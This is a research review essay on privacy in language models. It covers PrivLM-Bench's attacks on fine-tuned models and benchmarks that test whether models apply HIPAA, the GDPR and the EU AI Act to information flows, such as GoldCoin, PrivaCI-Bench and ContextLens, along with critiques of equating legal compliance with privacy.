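Developers who use differential privacy usually report its strength as a number called epsilon. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *PrivLM-Bench*, argue that epsilon is not enough to compare models, because its meaning varies between versions of differential privacy. They add that the guarantee assumes an unrealistically powerful attacker, and that a faulty implementation can break it without changing the reported number.

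Their main objection is that differential privacy protects only the data used in training. If a hospital fine-tunes a model this way, the added noise protects the records it trained on, but not the symptoms a patient later types into the finished model.

PrivLM-Bench tests both kinds of data. The researchers fine-tuned public models, including BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, on standard language-understanding tasks, both with differential privacy (epsilon of 8, delta of 0.00001) and without it. They then ran three attacks on the models.

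For data extraction, they planted canaries, which are invented secrets such as a false phone number, in the training data. They repeated the first canary of each type 10 times, the next 20 times, and so on. Then they ranked each canary against other possible values by the model's confidence:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

With 100 candidates, a canary in first place scores 6.6 and one in 50th place scores 1. The researchers counted a canary as exposed if the model ranked it above every unplanted candidate of the same type. This measures what the model has retained but does not show that the model would write the secret out.

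For membership inference, they compared the model's confidence in a text with the confidence expected if the text had been in the training data and if it had not. For embedding inversion, they ran GEIA on texts that users might submit after training. The table gives results for full fine-tuning on QNLI, where random guessing would get 50% accuracy. The membership figure is the probability that the attack ranks a training text above an unused one, so 50% means the attack did no better than chance.

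| Model | Differential privacy | Task accuracy | Membership | Canaries exposed | Inversion F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | No | 90.1% | 50.1% | Not tested | 24.8% |
| BERT base | Yes | 77.7% | 50.1% | Not tested | 25.6% |
| RoBERTa large | No | 93.4% | 61.1% | Not tested | 20.5% |
| RoBERTa large | Yes | 84.3% | 50.2% | Not tested | 22.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | No | 83.0% | 82.4% | 99.6% | 32.9% |
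| GPT-2 XL | Yes | 55.6% | 53.3% | 42.5% | 33.3% |

Differential privacy sharply reduced leakage of training data where there was any. It made almost no difference to inversion, as Li and colleagues had predicted. The loss of accuracy varied greatly. RoBERTa large lost 9 percentage points, while GPT-2 XL ended up little better than random guessing. On another task, FLAN-T5 XL, a larger model already trained to follow instructions, lost only about 4 points with prefix tuning, which trains a few added vectors and leaves the model itself unchanged.

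The guarantee covers one record at a time, and every planted canary appeared at least ten times, so the exposed canaries do not contradict it. At epsilon 8, ten copies raise the factor to e^80, which is too large to give any practical protection. A phone number in a clinic's email signature could appear in hundreds of records, so developers would need to remove duplicates or apply the guarantee to each person's records as a group.

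### What a failed attack proves

Li and colleagues have mixed evidence for their conclusion that real attacks are much weaker than defences assume. Membership inference failed on BERT even without differential privacy, so its failure on the protected BERT doesn't show whether the defence works. The GPT-2 XL result is much more informative, because the attack worked well without the defence and hardly at all with it.

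The researchers found that methods such as prefix tuning leak less than full fine-tuning. This is an advantage for RoBERTa large, which reached 92.2% accuracy with prefix tuning and no differential privacy, while membership inference reached only 50.4%. Membership inference also failed against GPT-2 XL under prefix tuning, but GPT-2 XL scored only 52.3% on the task, so the attack may have failed because the model had learned very little.

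The formal guarantee is weak at an epsilon of 8. If an attacker accepts wrongly accusing 1% of the people whose records were not used, the epsilon and delta in these experiments would still allow the attacker to identify up to 99.97% of those whose records were. The actual attack on the protected GPT-2 XL identified 1.46%. The guarantee is useful only against a more cautious attacker. It limits one who accepts a single false accusation in 10,000 to identifying about 30%. Most of the protection in the table was therefore measured rather than guaranteed, and a better attack could reduce it to the much weaker formal limit.

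Li and colleagues recommend developing stronger attacks, and relaxing the worst-case assumption behind defences to match what attacks can do in practice, so that models lose less accuracy. The first recommendation is sound, but the second is risky for data that stays sensitive for decades. Noise on embeddings was also adequate against the attacks of its day, and a developer cannot add more noise to vectors once someone has stolen them.

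## Judging privacy by context and by law

Li's studies of ChatGPT and of embeddings, and later PrivLM-Bench, measured privacy by how much private text an attacker could recover. This measure does not distinguish harmful disclosures from harmless ones. A doctor who sends a patient's record to a specialist discloses a lot but does nothing wrong. The New Bing gave out only public addresses, but it moved them into a setting where a spammer could easily collect them. In 2024, Li's group therefore began to ask whether a given flow of information is appropriate.

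In *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization* (2025), Niloofar Mireshghallah and *AGENTDOXX* co-author Tianshi Li reviewed about 1,300 papers and found that 92% still dealt with memorisation and leakage.

### Contextual integrity

The group based its new work on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of its context, such as medicine or education. Five parameters describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the conditions for sharing the information, such as consent or confidentiality).

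*Privacy Checklist* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a surgeon, Alice, who shares an operation report with her patient, Bob. The table compares this with Alice sending the same report to Bob's employer.

| Parameter | First flow | Second flow |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Alice, a surgeon | Alice, a surgeon |
| Recipient | Bob | Bob's employer |
| Subject | Bob | Bob |
| Type of information | Operation report | Operation report |
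| Transmission principle | No written authorisation | No written authorisation |
| Verdict | Permitted | Prohibited |

The verdicts follow HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Section 164.502 lets health care providers give patients their own information. Under section 164.508, providers generally need the patient's written authorisation to send it to an employer, with narrow exceptions. If Bob signs an authorisation, the transmission principle changes and the second flow becomes lawful too. A filter that detects medical details would treat all these flows alike.

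Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Context Reasoner*, write the test as a formula. For a set of flows F and a context with transmission principles P,

F complies ⇔ for every (s, d, r, i) in F, some p in P makes p(s, d, r, i) true

where s is the subject, d the sender, r the recipient and i the type of information. Read literally, the formula lets one satisfied principle make a flow acceptable even if another rule forbids it. Real laws contain exceptions and prohibitions, and much of the group's work concerns how to handle them.

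### Teaching models to apply a law

The group's methods all classify a described case as permitted, prohibited or not covered under a given law. *GoldCoin* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses the shortage of public court cases for training. The researchers split HIPAA's Privacy Rule into separate provisions and had GPT-4 write a short story for each provision that permits or forbids a disclosure. They filtered out stories that lacked a parameter or reached the wrong verdict, which left 309 invented cases. They then fine-tuned four small open models on these and on 309 real cases outside HIPAA, and tested the models on other real court cases.

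The best model was 99.5% accurate at determining whether HIPAA applied, but determining whether HIPAA permitted a disclosure was harder. Training raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on that task from 50.5% to 75.7%, and the best of the four models reached 79.4%. But 87 of the 107 test cases were permitted, so always answering "permitted" would have scored 81.3%. Macro-F1 is a better measure here because it gives the rare verdict as much weight as the common one. Mistral-7B's macro-F1 rose from 49% to 67%, while always answering "permitted" would score about 45%. Training evidently improved the model's ability to recognize forbidden disclosures, but not enough to make its verdicts reliable.

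Privacy Checklist looks up the law instead of training a model. Li and colleagues turned all of HIPAA into a searchable tree, with 231 provisions that permit a disclosure, 32 that prohibit one, and links between cross-referenced provisions. They added a graph of social roles because a search for "surgeon" will not find a rule about "covered entities", HIPAA's term for the providers, insurers and clearing houses it binds. The program retrieves provisions that seem relevant and gives them to a model along with the case. Across six models, the best retrieval method averaged 80.4% on the real cases, compared with about 74% when the models reasoned step by step without the legal text.

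The models remained poor at recognising prohibited disclosures. The researchers read GPT-4's reasoning and found that it tended to assume unstated conditions were met. For example, if a rule allowed disclosure with the patient's authorisation, the model might assume the patient had given it. Newer models also miss many prohibited disclosures. In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) ran six more recent models on the same court cases. The most accurate, GPT-5.4-mini, was right 87.8% of the time but permitted 11 of the 20 prohibited disclosures.

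*PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extended the testing to the GDPR and the EU AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to their risk. The table shows the sources of the benchmark's 6,348 cases.

| Law | Permitted | Prohibited | Not applicable | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | 86 | 19 | 106 | US court cases |
| GDPR | 675 | 2,462 | 0 | Mainly company privacy policies (permitted); court and enforcement cases (prohibited) |
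| AI Act | 1,029 | 971 | 1,000 | Stories by GPT-4o |

The AI Act had no case law yet, so the researchers listed possible chains of answers to an online questionnaire, the Compliance Checker, and had GPT-4o write a story to fit each chain. These cases were difficult. The best of six models, QwQ-32B, scored 78.2% on them, whereas GPT-4o-mini scored 92.0% on the GDPR. Retrieval had helped with HIPAA but often lowered accuracy here. Mistral-7B fell from 72.3% to 43.4% on GDPR cases when it searched for provisions itself. Accuracy improved when the researchers supplied the correct provisions and parameters, so the search probably caused the drop.

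The high GDPR scores should be interpreted with some caution. The prohibited cases come from enforcement records and the permitted ones mostly from company policies, so a model could score well by recognising the kind of event described, without applying the law.

Hu and colleagues used 80% of the benchmark to train Context Reasoner. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model (one that writes out long reasoning before it answers), produced legal reasoning for the training cases, and a smaller model, OpenThinker-7B, was trained to imitate it. The researchers then trained this smaller model further with reinforcement learning. It judged each case and received a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the label and 0 if it did not, and training made rewarded answers more likely.

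Average accuracy reached 88.29%, which the researchers present as a gain of 17.64 percentage points over Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model from which other researchers had made OpenThinker. OpenThinker started at 79.71%, and imitation alone raised it to 87.36%. Reinforcement learning therefore added less than one point, or about four more correct verdicts among some 1,270 test cases. It helped more with multiple-choice questions about the parties and information in a case, where accuracy rose from 71.75% to 75.33%.

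In 2026 the group extended this approach to general safety rules with *GSPR*, which trains a model to identify the safety policy that a request or answer violates. *OmniCompliance-100K* adds a large collection of compliance cases tied to rules from many fields.

### ContextLens: admitting what the case leaves out

In ContextLens, Li and colleagues drop the earlier methods' assumption that a case description contains enough facts for a verdict. They give the example of a user, whose age is not stated, who accepts ChatGPT's terms and conditions. Most models would treat this as valid consent, but if the user is a child under 13 in the EU, the GDPR requires a guardian's authorisation.

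ContextLens queries the model about individual provisions and combines the answers using fixed rules, instead of having the model give an overall verdict. To prepare the GDPR for this method, the researchers sorted its provisions into four levels with help from GPT-4o, and a legal expert checked the result.

| Level, highest priority first | What it covers | Examples from the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
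| Scope | Whether the law applies at all | Articles 2 and 3 |
| Special conditions | Particular situations and exceptions | Children's consent (Article 8), health and other sensitive data (9), employment (88) |
| Common provisions | Ordinary duties and rights | Lawful grounds for using data (6), the right to have data erased (17) |
| General principles | Aims behind the whole law | Article 5 |

A GDPR case then goes through these steps:

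1. The model reads the case and the text of the provisions, and answers "yes", "no" or "not sure" for each provision.
2. Rules combine the answers within each level. For scope, one matching provision is enough unless an exemption applies. For the general principles, the case must satisfy all of them. A single violation is enough to fail the common provisions.
3. If two levels disagree, the higher one prevails.
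4. If the program cannot confirm any ground for permission, it answers "prohibited".
5. It lists every "not sure" as a fact that might change the verdict.

The third step follows a legal maxim that a specific rule prevails over a general one, so in ContextLens the rules on sensitive data in Article 9 override the ordinary grounds in Article 6. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some legal scholars think a company must satisfy both. They justify the fourth step by arguing that wrongly permitting a violation does more harm than wrongly flagging a lawful case, and they want a person to review any prohibition that results from uncertainty.

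For the AI Act, the model answers the Compliance Checker's questions, most of which include "None of the above" as an option. The program uses the answers to move through the questionnaire until it reaches a verdict.

The table compares ContextLens with simply asking for the verdict. The last four models are reasoning models.

| Model | AI Act, direct | AI Act, ContextLens | GDPR, direct | GDPR, ContextLens |
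|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.67% | 86.60% | 86.88% | 88.85% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.16% | 88.11% | 92.19% | 91.87% |
| GPT-4o | 75.33% | 87.50% | 92.19% | 89.31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.00% | 86.31% | 90.44% | 80.89% |
| o3-mini | 84.83% | 85.09% | 88.69% | 85.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.00% | 89.16% | 92.03% | 83.12% |
| GPT-5 | 74.83% | 86.33% | 87.57% | 81.85% |

With ContextLens, GPT-4o-mini averaged 89.99% over the two laws, ahead of the specially trained Context Reasoner at 88.25%. But the AI Act test favors the method, because GPT-4o wrote the test cases from chains of answers to the Compliance Checker, and ContextLens uses a model to recover those answers and then runs them through the same questionnaire. The rise from 71.16% to 88.11% shows that GPT-4o-mini is good at recovering the answers. It is weak evidence that the method would work on a real dispute, where the facts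 aren't written to fit a questionnaire.

On the GDPR, where most of the test cases are real, ContextLens helped Llama slightly and made all four reasoning models worse. Li and colleagues attribute this to excessive doubt. Gemini marked an average of 7.5 provisions per case as uncertain, compared with 5.2 for GPT-4o-mini, and DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered ambiguous points at length. Defaulting to "prohibited" explains only part of the loss. When the researchers left out the 31 cases in which Gemini had found no basis for either verdict, its accuracy rose to 85.09%, still well below the 92.03% it achieved when asked directly.

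### Missing facts and doubtful labels

Li and colleagues also found that between 98% and 100% of cases had at least one unknown, for all three models they examined and under both laws. They conclude that almost every case in current benchmarks lacks relevant facts. Two graduate students with legal training checked samples and almost always agreed that the facts were missing.

A verdict can be right even when some facts are missing. ContextLens tracks 32 possible unknowns under the GDPR, and a description of around 60 words will inevitably leave some of them open, including ones that would not affect the outcome. Agreement between the models on which GDPR facts were missing was also weak. When judging Article 6, GPT-4o-mini reported unknowns more often in the cases it got wrong (69%) than in those it got right (40%), but for Llama the two figures were almost equal.

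One example casts doubt on PrivaCI-Bench's labels. According to the case description, Microsoft updated its privacy policy, told all users by email and on its website, and did not reduce their rights. The benchmark labels this "permitted". Under ContextLens, Gemini's output distinguished informing users from obtaining their consent, and left open whether a contract made the processing necessary. It identified no lawful ground, so the program returned "prohibited", which counted as an error. Li and colleagues concede that the case may be prohibited. The description does not mention which data Microsoft processes or why, so neither verdict follows from it.

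The "permitted" labels in PrivaCI-Bench rest on the assumption that large companies' policies are lawful because the companies draft them carefully to meet privacy standards. No judge or regulator supplied the labels. The assumption is a reasonable guess about most policies, but it presupposes what the test is supposed to check. In the GDPR test set, 150 of 628 cases are labeled "permitted". If a tenth of those labels were wrong, accuracy could shift by up to 2.4 percentage points, which is more than the difference between GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 when asked directly. Training on the labels compounds the problem because Context Reasoner was rewarded for matching them.

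Doubtful labels don't explain all the reasoning models' errors. In another case, a doctor's website had no privacy policy, so patients could not learn what happened to their data. DeepSeek-R1 answered "permitted" on the grounds that a contract might justify the processing. Its reasoning mentioned the lack of transparency but treated it as a separate issue. A benchmark that accepted "cannot tell" as an answer would distinguish such mistakes from justified doubt.

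### Is legal compliance the same as privacy?

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) object to the whole approach in *Position*. They name GoldCoin and Privacy Checklist among the works that, in their view, confuse breaking a law with violating privacy. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy. Norms also differ between communities in ways that statutes may not capture.

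Shvartzshnaider and Duddu point to gaps in the law, but they also object that a method that takes a statute as its norm leaves out a step of Nissenbaum's theory. That step is to judge whether a norm or a new practice is legitimate by considering who gains and who loses, how it affects values such as fairness, and whether it serves the purpose of the context. They do not dismiss the existing work as useless, but they think its use of the theory's name misleads readers.

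Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, repeat the complaint that researchers often reduce contextual integrity to regulatory compliance. They rely heavily on Shvartzshnaider and Duddu here, so they support the same argument without adding independent evidence. Their paper has a narrower subject, tools that protect what users type into chatbots. They add that surveys are an imperfect substitute for law, because individual preferences may miss the collective side of privacy.

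GoldCoin's data illustrate the objection. To find training examples outside HIPAA, Fan and colleagues searched for court cases tagged "Privacy Violation". The verdict "not applicable" can therefore cover serious privacy violations. If Bob tells a neighbour in confidence about his operation and the neighbour posts it online, HIPAA does not apply, but few people would call that flow of information appropriate.

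The best argument for judging privacy by law is that legal labels carry authority. A test needs correct answers, and contextual integrity does not provide them by itself. Thornton and colleagues point out that the theory evaluates a flow of information against an established norm but does not determine what that norm should be. Someone accountable has to decide that. A court applies a published rule to known facts, and the losing side can usually appeal. Researchers who write their own norms, or take them from a survey, have no comparable authority.

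This reply is a good defence of labels that come from courts and regulators, but those make up at most 2,673 of the 6,348 labels in PrivaCI-Bench, or 42%. The others are based on company policies or on stories written by GPT-4o. The reply also justifies only testing whether models can apply privacy law, which is narrower than what the group claims. A correct legal verdict doesn't establish whether the people concerned would find the flow of information acceptable.

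A model can also judge privacy unreliably when the rules are authoritative. Thornton and colleagues had models label 105 invented documents, mostly from a clinic, and compared the labels with a policy written by a person. The models identified the right level of sensitivity for 78 to 86% of the documents, but one model reproduced the list of roles allowed to see a document only 23% of the time. When the researchers repeated identical requests five times, between 13 and 124 of 2,520 access decisions changed, depending on the model. They recommend that accountable people write the policy and that ordinary software enforce it, so that the model receives only documents the user may see. ContextLens partly matches this recommendation because fixed rules produce the verdict, but a language model still decides whether the facts satisfy each provision.
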